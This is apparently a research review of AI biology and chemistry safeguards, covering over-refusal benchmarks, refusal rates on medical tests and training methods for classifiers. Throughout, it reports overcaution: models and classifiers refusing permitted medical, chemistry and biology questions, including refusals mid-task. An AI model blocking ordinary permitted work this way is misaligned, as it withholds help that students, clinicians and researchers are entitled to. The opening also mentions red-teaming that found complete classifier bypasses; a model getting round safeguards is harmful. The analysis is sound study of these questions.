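*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how testers from the two governments' AI institutes, working with Anthropic, found a range of weaknesses in its classifiers, both before and after deployment. Some weaknesses in early versions were so serious that an attacker could have bypassed detection completely, and Anthropic says it has patched them. A score on a fixed test set would probably not have revealed these weaknesses.

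Keeping a test secret has drawbacks. A developer who sees only a single score can tell that something is wrong but not what to fix. More detailed feedback helps, but each round lets the developer adjust the safeguard to that particular test set, which makes the score a worse guide to how the safeguard handles other hazards. The test's owner can avoid this by using one part of the set to find problems and saving the rest for a final check. Outsiders also have to trust that the owner wrote good questions and marked them correctly.

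### Should experts write the training examples too?

Developers agree on the need for some expert checking. They have less evidence on whether experts should also write realistic hazardous examples for training.

The case for relying on substitutes is that they have worked fairly well under hard testing. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on machine-written data, and the classifiers held up well against paid attackers. NNSA improved the nuclear classifier with a list of indicators and some example prompts. If a few hundred secret items are enough to test a safeguard, there is little reason to write tens of thousands of realistic ones that somebody might steal.

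Supporters of expert-written examples can reply that the average score hides the errors that matter. A classifier can score well because most dangerous requests are easy to recognise, yet still fail on the few where the danger depends on one technical detail. Someone without specialist training may not know about that detail, so it may never reach the constitution or the machine-written data.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* offers some support for this. It found that overcautious models mostly refused questions closely adjacent to the dangerous areas and rarely refused ordinary biology. Those errors were refusals of permitted questions, but a model that misjudges the boundary in that way may well also answer questions it should refuse. BioSecBench-Refusal also depended on experts, because only someone who knows the biology could have hidden a realistic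 hazard in a data file.

Ordinary classifiers never see the policy behind their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that they have to infer it from similarities among the examples. Bad examples can therefore teach them the wrong rule. A model that reads the policy, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, avoids this problem. But OpenAI's technical report, *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still do better, and that they may be worth the effort for more complex risks. Biological weapons are presumably among the most complex. The report doesn't say that the samples have to contain real hazards, though, and experts can improve data a great deal by correcting labels or writing harmless examples.

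Expert-written hazardous examples would be most justified if a safeguard kept failing on a particular category of threat after its developers had improved the substitutes. Developers can find such failures with a secret test set. Experts could then write a few hazardous examples for that category alone, and the developers could protect them as strictly as the test set. The developers would also need new test items for the category, since the old ones would have guided the training. For hazards hidden in data files, a model that can analyse the files may help more than any number of new examples.

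## How often are harmless biology and chemistry refused?

In recent tests, most AI models answered nearly every harmless biology question. The most heavily guarded models are the main exceptions, and they mostly refuse people whose work or study is close to a dangerous subject. Claude Fable 5 refused far more widely when Anthropic launched it in June 2026, because the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions.

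### How researchers count over-refusals

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and counting how many it refuses. XSTest (2023) has 250 such requests, plus 200 unsafe ones for comparison. Recent models refuse so few of the harmless requests that the test is barely useful for ranking models.

According to Marshall and colleagues, OR-Bench, a later and larger set, compared 32 models and found a strong correlation between blocking toxic requests and wrongly rejecting harmless ones. This suggests that developers had mostly made their models stricter or more lenient overall, without making them much better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

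A model that never refuses gets a perfect score on harmless requests, so FORTRESS pairs each dangerous prompt with a harmless counterpart and scores models on both. It covers political violence and other crimes as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A pair might ask how to contaminate a town's water and how a water company tests for contamination. The two scores help identify models that refuse both prompts because they have learned to avoid the subject, as well as models that answer both because they have no useful safeguard.

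Developers also use over-refusal tests to decide how strict a classifier should be. For their 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues looked for the blocking thresholds that stopped the most attacks while keeping false positives within three limits: 5 extra percentage points on OR-Bench, 5% on single questions from WildChat (a public collection of chatbot conversations), and 0.5 extra percentage points on WildChat's longer conversations. Neither OR-Bench nor WildChat is mainly about chemistry, so the limits protect people with everyday questions, but a system could meet all three and still block a large share of chemists' questions.

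### False alarms outnumber real ones

Suppose again that a classifier reads a million biology conversations, 100 of them dangerous, and catches 95 of them. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, it raises about 5,000 false alarms, or about 53 for every dangerous conversation it catches. Even if it caught all 100, about 98% of its alarms would still be false. For half of its alarms to be correct when it catches 95, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless conversations.

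Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm a block does and how much it prevents. If a blocked student gets a slightly weaker answer from an older model, the harm is small. If the developer suspends accounts after a single alarm, it could lock out thousands of innocent people. Most people who ask a dangerous question probably never act on the answer, and some could get it elsewhere, so the case for accepting these false alarms rests on how bad the few remaining cases could be.

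### An average can hide the cost to specialists

The 0.5% average in this example could also hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose specialists have 2% of the million conversations, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of theirs but only 0.1% of everyone else's. That produces about 4,000 false alarms in 20,000 specialist conversations and 980 in the other 980,000. The overall rate is still about 0.5%, although the classifier is close to unusable for specialists.

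Something similar happened with the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers. Sharma and colleagues measured wrongful blocking on several kinds of harmless material:

| Material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| A random sample of Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without them |
| Ordinary users' chemistry questions from WildChat | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% the model itself refused |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam | 1.50% |
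| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

The figure for Claude.ai comes from 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. Probably few of those conversations were about advanced chemistry. The classifiers nearly doubled the refusal rate for ordinary users' chemistry questions, from 3.6% to 7.0%.

A chemist who asked 20 questions a day would be blocked about once every three days at the MMLU rate and about five times a day at the GPQA rate. Working chemists' questions differ from exam questions, so their actual block rate could be higher or lower. GPQA's chemistry questions often describe chains of reactions, which a classifier may label as instructions for making something. Still, a safeguard that blocks a quarter of graduate-level chemistry questions is a serious obstacle for chemists, and the Claude.ai average doesn't reflect this.

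### What BioTIER tests

BioTIER is the most detailed refusal test for biology. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrowest, highest-risk topics, such as getting round controls on dangerous pathogens | Not general users; perhaps a few specially vetted biosecurity testers |
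| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Detailed methods with real scientific uses and notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and general or well-known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

The experts varied the prompts' tone, length and directness so that a model could not do well just by spotting alarming words. Some prompts do not name the organism, for the same reason.

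Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers, asking each question ten times without tools or follow-up questions. Three smaller models then graded each reply by majority vote on whether it contained the specific information requested. A full answer with a warning counted as an answer, while a reply that gave only general information counted as a refusal. All three grading models gave the same verdict on about 96% of the replies they graded.

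This scoring rule matters for models that OpenAI has trained to give safe completions. If such a model answers a dangerous prompt with a general explanation, BioTIER counts the answer as a successful refusal. If it answers a harmless prompt just as generally, BioTIER counts that as an over-refusal, even though the user got something useful.

### What BioTIER found

The models differed enormously on the dangerous and dual-use prompts and much less on the harmless ones. These are some of the results from the original runs:

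| Model | Dangerous and dual-use prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | Between 86.3% and 89.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | Between 95.3% and 97.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | About 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | About 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | About 98% or more |

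Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. SecureBio, which made the test, therefore describes over-refusal of legitimate science as a problem in only a minority of models. Almost all of the models with serious over-refusal were Anthropic's.

A rough way to combine the two columns is to subtract the share of harmless prompts a model refuses from the share of dangerous ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that answers everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of dangerous prompts but scores only about 73 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 scores at least 81 and Grok 4.20 about 76 to 78. This score treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which few people would accept for biological weapons. Still, Sonnet 4.6's extra strictness achieved very little. It refused 1.5 percentage points more of the dangerous prompts than Opus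 4.8 did, and at least 10 points more of the harmless ones.

One dangerous theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest Claude models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. So a model can refuse harmless questions near the boundary and still have a large gap in its refusals of dangerous ones.

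### Where the wrong refusals were

The wrong refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were concentrated near the boundary between harmless and hazardous content, in subjects such as virology, biosafety and the general history or nature of biological weapons. Ten of the 24 harmless themes are near this boundary. If the 144 harmless prompts are spread evenly over the themes, about 60 are near it. Sonnet 4.6 refused about 34 harmless prompts in total, so it could have refused around half of those 60 while answering nearly all the prompts on ordinary biology.

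The 76.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model answers biology questions in general. A student revising cell biology would probably see few refusals, while a public health official asking about biosafety might see many. With only 144 prompts, the figure also has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

Other models' high scores also need some caution, because the harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones. A model that refused only detailed practical questions could therefore do well on both halves without judging danger very accurately. Marshall and colleagues found that recent OpenAI and Google models lean towards refusing practical questions, whereas Anthropic's more often refuse conceptual ones as well. Working biologists' harmless questions are often detailed and practical. BioTIER has some prompts like this, such as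 those on molecular biology techniques, but GPT-5.5's near-perfect score may still overstate its performance. Its filter blocked 40% of the routine research tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal.

BioTIER also counts every refusal of its 149 dual-use prompts as correct, because its makers think that general users shouldn't get those answers. A virologist with a good reason to ask but no special access would regard such a refusal as a loss.

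### Google and OpenAI changed course within weeks

On 2 July 2026, the BioTIER team repeated the test on four models with the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous and dual-use prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%.

Google seems to have added a filter outside the Gemini model itself. In the original run, none of Gemini's refusals came from the developer API, but in July nearly all of them did. Google had assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro as below the level at which it considers a model critically dangerous for weapons of mass destruction, so it described its safeguards as precautionary.

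Each of the four models' scores on harmless prompts changed by at most about 2 points, or roughly three prompts. Marshall and colleagues treat Gemini as evidence that a developer can make a model safer without making it less useful. That seems right for students and other general users, but the evidence is weaker for researchers, because Gemini may now refuse many more of their dual-use questions, and the test counts those refusals as an improvement.

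On the page for its life-science access programme, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. The programme gives selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas, after a review of their biosafety, security and intended use. It is open only to institutions with an OpenAI service agreement, which excludes most individuals and probably many small laboratories.

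### Claude Fable 5 launches with biology blocked

None of these results covers Claude Fable 5, whose restrictions were much broader. When Anthropic announced the model on 9 June 2026, it said that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In this "fallback", as Anthropic calls it, the user still gets an answer and is notified of the switch.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted that approach because it was worried about well-resourced attackers doing risky biological research, and because its models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test it described, models of Fable's class did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, without specific training for the task.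 The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and no blocklist of weapons questions would cover it.

According to the announcement, all of Fable 5's safeguards together also triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most people were using the model for something other than biology, so the safeguards could have blocked nearly all biology and still stayed under 5%. Biologists could therefore learn almost nothing from the figure about how often their own requests would be blocked.

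Users quickly noticed the blocking. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that it became a running joke, and that one observer complained the model wouldn't explain how babies are made. Some users also had sessions stop mid-task.

### The July study of medical questions

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured the effect on medical questions before Anthropic relaxed the safeguards. They gave eight published tests to Fable 5, two older Claude models and GPT-5, and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused questions on six of the tests:

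| Test | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA (conclusions of research papers) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA, text questions (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, questions with images | 400 | 8.0% |
| PathVQA (images of diseased tissue) | 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench (diagnosis of rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% |

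The other models refused at most 0.4% of questions on the three exam and research-paper tests in text form, and none on RareBench. According to the paper's summary, Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of questions, depending on the test. But its refusals on the other tests already add up to the total of 1,945, which implies that it refused none on the remaining two tests, both of which use radiology images.

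On MedQA, 92.3% of refusals were on questions from Step 1 of the exam, which covers the basic science taught before clinical training. Step 1 questions made up only 45.1% of those Fable 5 answered. By these figures, it refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and about 3% of the others. The safeguard would therefore have affected first-year medical students much more often than doctors asking how to treat a patient.

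RareBench is an exception to that pattern. It lists a patient's symptoms and asks for ten likely diagnoses, which is a clinical task. Okonkwo and colleagues thought the wording of their prompt, which asked the model to act as a clinical support system, might have caused the refusals. They reworded it and retried the 1,115 refused cases, but Fable 5 still refused 1,011.

The kind of disease mattered more. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of the cases in one collection, and most of those reviewed were severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. It refused 48.8% in another collection, where the cases it answered were nearly all autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper presents these rates as results for the original wording, but they match the reworded run. Nobody has explained why a classifier would treat inherited childhood diseases as more dangerous than autoimmune ones. Perhaps the symptom lists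 for the inherited diseases contain more biochemistry.

### How much did users lose?

The study found no sign that an older model had answered the refused questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* offers a likely explanation. Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged questions to Opus 4.8, but API users got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback. The refusal rates therefore apply to API users who hadn't turned it on, not to people using the apps.

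On exam-style medical questions, Opus 4.8 did nearly as well as Fable 5. Opus 4.8 got 95.0% of MedQA right, and Fable 5 got 96.6% of the questions it answered. On RareBench, Opus 4.8 put the correct disease first in 27.4% of cases. Fable 5 did so in 39.4% of the 104 cases it answered after the rewording, though those cases may have been easier than the rest.

Users lose less from a fallback when the older model is almost as capable as Fable 5. They lose the most in advanced research, where Fable 5's additional ability would be most valuable and, Anthropic thinks, most dangerous. Improving the fallback model can't solve this completely, because the safeguard depends on that model being less capable.

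### The August change

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), Anthropic reported that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. After the update, Fable 5 could help with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and give health professionals more support.

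It still blocked questions that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. These now went to Claude Opus 5, a newer fallback model. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

If people kept asking the same mix of questions, the 85% drop means that at least 85% of the original safeguard's fallbacks must have been on requests that the new version lets through. But in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under that description, the figure doesn't measure how often researchers were still blocked.

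Neither announcement gives the rate before or after the change. An 85% reduction would leave 15% of elementary questions blocked if the original safeguard blocked all of them, and 3% if it blocked one in five. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use content, but did not publish how much it missed. Okonkwo and colleagues used published tests, so repeating their study on the updated model would be a fairly easy way to find out how much changed for medicine.

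### Research biology stays restricted

LatchBio's tests of Fable 5.1 in September suggest that little had changed for researchers. On one set of 100 tasks about developing treatments, the model answered 7. It refused every long multi-step task and nearly everything about pathogens. It also refused some work with a less obvious risk, such as judging how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. It never refused tasks about laboratory animals such as zebrafish, and it readily wrote analysis software.

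Outside LatchBio's biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work. It had typically run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens by then. A late refusal wastes more of a researcher's time than an immediate one, and a classifier that reads only the opening request could not have caused it.

Anthropic later said, in a post about its support for scientists, that Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) says that Fable still has strong biology safeguards. The announcement directs biomedical organisations to Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions for approved users. They have to apply through a verification programme that Anthropic developed with the US government. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, but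 Anthropic says it has since expanded the programme.

### A wide policy or a poor classifier?

A harmless question can be blocked because the developer's rules prohibit it, or because a classifier misapplies rules that allow it. Users can't easily tell which happened. The developer can fix the first problem by narrowing the rules and the second by training the classifier better.

For Fable 5 at launch, the sources mostly point to a broad policy as the reason for the refusals. Anthropic announced the restriction the day it released the model, before anyone had complained, and later confirmed that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology. It also chose a different boundary for Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, biology questions to that model don't fall back at all, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in biology. The large drop in August followed a rewrite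 of the rules, but Anthropic retrained the classifier at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

But the classifier also made mistakes. Osmani, a software developer, lists several blocked requests, including code with a variable named "DNA" and work on control theory, a branch of engineering. A rule about biology shouldn't cover either, though another of Fable 5's safeguards may have blocked the control theory work. His list also includes a question about the model's favourite lobe-finned fish. That question is about biology, so the classifier may have blocked it as instructed.

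The medical results also look inconsistent. Fable 5 answered two of RareBench's three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and refused the third, though all three came from the same collection. It answered about 70% of MedQA's basic science questions, so the classifier missed most of them if the rules covered basic science, and wrongly blocked about 30% if they didn't. Some finer rule might explain the results, but Anthropic hasn't described one.

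LatchBio found another inconsistency that policy can't easily explain. Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of one set of tasks when it ran in one agent program and 16.8% of the same tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. The rules were presumably the same too. The comparison is fair only if LatchBio had turned off automatic fallbacks in Claude Code, since a task that went to an older model might not have counted as a refusal.

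The clearest errors came from the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers, which blocked 26.05% of GPQA questions. Their rules were narrow and explicitly allowed a wide range of ordinary chemistry, so the rules can't explain most of those blocks.

BioTIER's boundary refusals are harder to interpret. SecureBio thinks they are errors of judgement about borderline requests. But Anthropic says it deliberately blocks some very probably harmless requests to Fable 5 as a safety margin. The same policy in other models would produce the pattern BioTIER found. Outsiders would need to see each model's detailed rules to know which explanation is right.

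A safety margin also connects the two explanations, because a less accurate classifier gives its developer a reason to write wider rules. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, and that it preferred to release the model early with too much blocked. The company chose the wide policy partly because its classifier wasn't good enough for a narrower one.

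Better classifiers should shrink the margin, which would mostly help students, patients and doctors. They would help a virologist much less, because Anthropic intends to block the virologist's questions. Those questions will stay blocked until Anthropic changes its rules or approves the virologist for access.

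## Can harmless examples near the boundary reduce over-refusal?

Adding harmless examples that resemble dangerous ones has usually made both classifiers and refusal-trained models less likely to block legitimate requests. In Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers, it also improved detection. But these examples help only if they are labeled correctly, and they can't resolve cases where the same request is harmless from one person and dangerous from another.

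### Where the boundary falls

A trained safeguard has a decision boundary between the requests it allows and those it blocks. Training places this boundary somewhere between the examples labelled harmless and those labelled dangerous. If the gap between them is wide, the boundary could end up almost anywhere in it.

Imagine that every biology request has a place on a scale from 0 to 10, and that real danger starts at 8. The developer trains a classifier on a harmless example at 1 and a dangerous one at 9, and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between the highest harmless example and the lowest dangerous one. Adding a single example can then have very different effects:

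| Added example | Boundary | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Blocks harmless requests from 5 to 8 |
| A 7, labelled dangerous | 4 | Blocks harmless requests from 4 to 8 |
| A 7, labelled harmless | 8 | None |
| An 8.5, wrongly labelled harmless | 8.75 | Allows dangerous requests from 8 to 8.75 |

The same harmless text near the boundary can increase or reduce over-refusal, depending on its label. A team that wants to remove knowledge from a model might put a virology paper in the forget set, while a team that wants fewer wrongful refusals might label the same paper harmless. If a developer reused that forget set as dangerous examples for a classifier, the classifier would learn to flag ordinary virology.

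Real requests differ in many ways, so an added example mostly moves the part of the boundary near it. Training on harmless questions about viruses may not stop a model from refusing a toxicologist's harmless questions.

### Harmless categories in a constitution

Sharma and colleagues tested how harmless examples affected their chemical-weapons classifiers. They trained two versions that shared a general pool of harmless requests and answers, but only one also had data generated from the harmless half of the constitution. They found that the added data improved detection by over 40% with false positives held fixed.

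Training a classifier on harmless examples can help catch attacks by letting developers lower the blocking threshold. Suppose a classifier gives some ordinary chemistry questions a danger score of 0.9. To avoid blocking them, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.9, and an attack that scores 0.8 gets through. If training on harmless chemistry lowers those questions' scores to 0.3, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.4 and catch the attack. Developers can therefore use better harmless data to block fewer legitimate requests, catch more attacks, or do some of both.

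Some of the 40% may come from having more training data of any kind, since the version without the harmless categories presumably had less. But a follow-up experiment suggests that the content of the examples matters too. The constitution's categories fit into a grid, and this classifier should block only one cell:

| | Chemistry | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | Chemical weapons: block | Phishing, counterfeiting: allow |
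| **Harmless** | Medicines, cooking, water purification: allow | Gardening, essay writing: allow |

The team retrained the classifiers without each of the three "allow" groups in turn. Performance fell every time, especially for the classifier that reads answers, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. Each group may rule out a different shortcut. A classifier could do well in training by blocking all chemistry if it saw no harmless chemistry, or by blocking anything harmful if it saw no harmful requests on other subjects. An example can therefore be near the boundary because it shares either the dangerous request's subject or its intent.

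The harmless chemistry in the published constitution is mostly everyday or introductory, which may partly explain why the finished classifiers still blocked 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions. Better examples might not be enough. Sharma and colleagues found that, at a fixed detection rate, larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives on these questions, and concluded that small classifiers may lack the understanding needed for complex technical content. A classifier without that understanding can't learn much from examples whose harmlessness depends on chemical details.

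Developers can also use a safeguard's mistakes to choose which examples to add. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues looked for harmless categories that one version of a classifier tended to block, added them to the constitution and retrained, which reduced false positives. Anthropic later did something similar when it loosened the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

### When close examples do harm

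Some harmless examples from the same project made things worse. Sharma and colleagues used a model to generate attacks automatically, then balanced the successful ones with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. When they used these attacks and questions, the two together generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

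Data from the automated attacks improved the prototype, but the team left all of it out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because these harmless questions were too close to the harmful categories. On the imaginary scale, some of these examples may have been 8.5s labeled harmless.

Some attacks drew answers that looked harmful but didn't really address the dangerous question. When the team labelled all of these attacks dangerous, the resulting classifiers blocked too many harmless requests. The team then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question.

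Sharma and colleagues advise developers to check that harmless questions from automated red-teaming don't come near the boundary. They present this as practical experience and say they haven't tested all their advice in controlled experiments. The problem with such questions is probably unreliable labels rather than closeness itself, so the advice doesn't necessarily conflict with the case for boundary examples. A language model can safely label a question about cooking, but its labels are least reliable near the boundary, where each mistake also does the most damage.

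### Boundary examples in refusal training

Refusal training shows a similar benefit, but with some loss of safety. The 2024 method that trained models to break off partway through harmful answers made Llama 3 70B much harder to attack, but the model also wrongly refused 64.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* reports that wrong refusals fell to 18.0% when the team added 200 XSTest examples to the training data, while the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%.

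The team tested the model on the XSTest questions they hadn't used for training. The paper's wording suggests that all 200 added examples were harmless. If so, only 50 of the 250 harmless questions were left for testing, and the 18.0% refusal rate represents nine refusals. The true rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. A bigger concern is that the test questions came from the same source as the training examples. The model may have learned what XSTest questions look like, and might improve less on other kinds of harmless questions.

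*FalseReject* (2025) offers a much larger set of boundary examples, with 16,000 requests that seem toxic but aren't, in 44 safety-related categories. Language models wrote the requests by working against one another, which made the requests more varied and difficult than those in earlier sets. Each comes with a structured response that covers the contexts in which the request would be safe or unsafe. In tests, 29 leading models often refused such requests. Fine-tuning on the set greatly reduced unnecessary refusals in ordinary models and made reasoning models safer, without damaging their general language ability.

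### The same molecule in harmful and harmless requests

Many XSTest questions depend on a word with two meanings, such as "shoot" in a question about photography. Chemistry questions can be harder to classify, because a harmless question and a dangerous one may be about the same substance.

In *SafeMol*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a training set to address this problem. They collected 618 hazardous molecules, mostly from regulators' lists, and paired each with requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. It should refuse to give an experimental procedure for making the molecule, but answer other chemistry requests, which can involve the same molecule without explaining how to make it. The set also includes ordinary requests for procedures involving harmless molecules. They then trained Omni-Mol v2, a model that reads both text and molecular structures, on 3,052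 of these examples.

| Request | Right response | Refused before training: text only / with structures | Refused after training: text only / with structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure for a hazardous molecule | Refuse | 50% / 8% | 100% / 98% |
| Other task with a hazardous molecule | Answer | 2% / 5% | 1% / 1% |
| Procedure for a harmless molecule | Answer | 0% / 0% | 15.6% / 10.7% |

After training on the pairs, the model refused nearly every dangerous procedure for hazardous molecules and almost no permitted question about the same substances. However, it also began refusing some procedures for harmless molecules.

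One might expect the model to have refused harmless molecules that looked like hazardous ones. To check, the team compared molecules by Tanimoto similarity, which measures how many structural features they share:

similarity = *c* ÷ (*a* + *b* − *c*)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of features in the two molecules and *c* is the number they have in common. The average similarity to hazardous training molecules was 0.28 for the refused molecules and 0.25 for the answered ones, so resemblance explains little of the over-refusal. There were only 13 to 19 refusals to analyse, though. The refused group also included a molecule with a similarity of 0.64, while no answered molecule exceeded 0.36, so a very close resemblance might still matter.

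The type of request is a more likely cause. Every forbidden example asked for a procedure, so the model could get many of the training examples right by becoming more likely to refuse any request for a procedure. This fits what happened when more training data was added. Refusals of permitted questions about hazardous molecules tended to fall, while refusals of ordinary procedures rose. The developer of such a model would probably gain more from adding harmless procedures than from adding more molecules that resemble hazardous ones.

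Wang and colleagues also tried six request wordings that weren't in the training data. Wrong refusals rose to 30.3% with text alone and 24.6% with structures. The model may have learned to allow only familiar wordings, but the increase could also come from one of the six, which mentioned an attacker evading the authorities. Refusing that request isn't obviously a mistake. If the team used the six wordings equally often and the model always refused that one, those refusals would account for the whole increase.

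### Reasons instead of refusal phrases

Developers can also reduce over-refusal by changing the responses to harmful requests, without adding harmless requests. Most refusals in training data begin with a stock phrase, such as an apology, followed by an explanation. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two parts. They fine-tuned several small models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the responses to the harmful requests.

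| Response to each harmful request | Harmless XSTest questions answered: Llama 3.1 8B / Mistral 7B | Harmful requests answered, across both models and two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 39% / 49% | 0–2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% / 56% | 1–5% |
| Reason only | 71% / 75% | 2–6% |
| Reason in general terms | 66% / 69% | 2–4% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% / 83% | 4–8% |

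A general reason for refusing might warn that "this kind of behavior" is illegal, and a specific one that counterfeiting money is illegal. The specific reason probably works better because it fits only requests about counterfeiting, whereas a stock apology fits any request that contains an alarming word. The model therefore has to use more of the request's meaning to produce the specific reason.

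The order matters too. Moving the stock phrase from the beginning to the end raised the share of harmless questions answered from 39% to 60% for Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral. This helps explain why Si and colleagues had such good results when they kept each refusal but put an explanation before it.

Helpfulness improved greatly, but compliance with harmful requests also rose, from at most 2% with standard refusals to as much as 8% with specific reasons. A developer might reasonably reject that tradeoff for weapons. However, on tests that disguise harmful requests, models trained on reasons alone did about as well as those trained on standard refusals. Kim and Kim report the same trend with larger safety datasets, but their training requests covered general harms, not expert biology.

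### What experts have to supply

Anyone can tell that a question about photography is harmless, but fewer people can judge a question about a virology method. BioTIER found that the strictest models' mistakes were concentrated near the boundary, where that judgement is hardest.

Experts can help most by writing matched pairs of requests that are as similar as possible except for the detail that makes one dangerous. If the two also differ in length or tone, a safeguard may learn those differences instead. Experts should also give a reason for each label. This lets other people label similar cases consistently, and the developer can use the reason as a training response, as Kim and Kim did.

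An attacker can also learn from a good pair, because comparing the two requests shows which detail the experts consider dangerous. The written reason may confirm it. A large set of such pairs would be an attention hazard even if it contained no answers. Making the two requests more alike improves the training data but also shows more precisely where the hazard is.

Vaguer reasons would reveal less, but models would probably also learn less from them. In Kim and Kim's experiment, the share of harmless questions that models answered was about 14 percentage points lower when they were trained on general reasons instead of specific ones. The loss could be larger in virology, where a model may not be able to work out the missing detail.

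Developers could keep the dangerous half of each pair and the reasons under strict security, and share only the harmless half. Even then, a collection of questions that all stop just short of a hazard would show roughly where it is. Mixing in harmless questions less closely related to the hazard would make the pattern less obvious.

I think it's better to start by collecting requests that a safeguard has wrongly blocked. Experts would only have to confirm that each one is harmless, without writing a dangerous counterpart. But each added example could move the boundary closer to the real hazard, so the developer should test each new version of the safeguard on a secret set of dangerous requests to check that it doesn't miss more of them than before.

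### When the answer depends on who asks

Even perfect labelling can't solve the problem if the same words are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a general question about how antibodies recognise viruses. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but so might someone who wants to modify a virus to escape the immune system.

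Suppose 1,000 people ask such a question and one of them is malicious. A safeguard that judges only the text must treat them all alike, so it either helps the attacker or blocks 999 legitimate users. More training examples can't change this. If experts label the question harmless in some examples and dangerous in others, the inconsistent labels only add noise. Users can explain their purpose, but the explanation isn't proof because an attacker can invent one.

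Wybitul proposes basing the decision whether to answer partly on information that is harder to fake. Experts would divide sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof each requires. Basic biology would stay open to everyone, moderately risky material might require an identity check, and the riskiest might require a biosafety certificate. The system would classify each answer as the model writes it, then check whether the user has permission to see that category.

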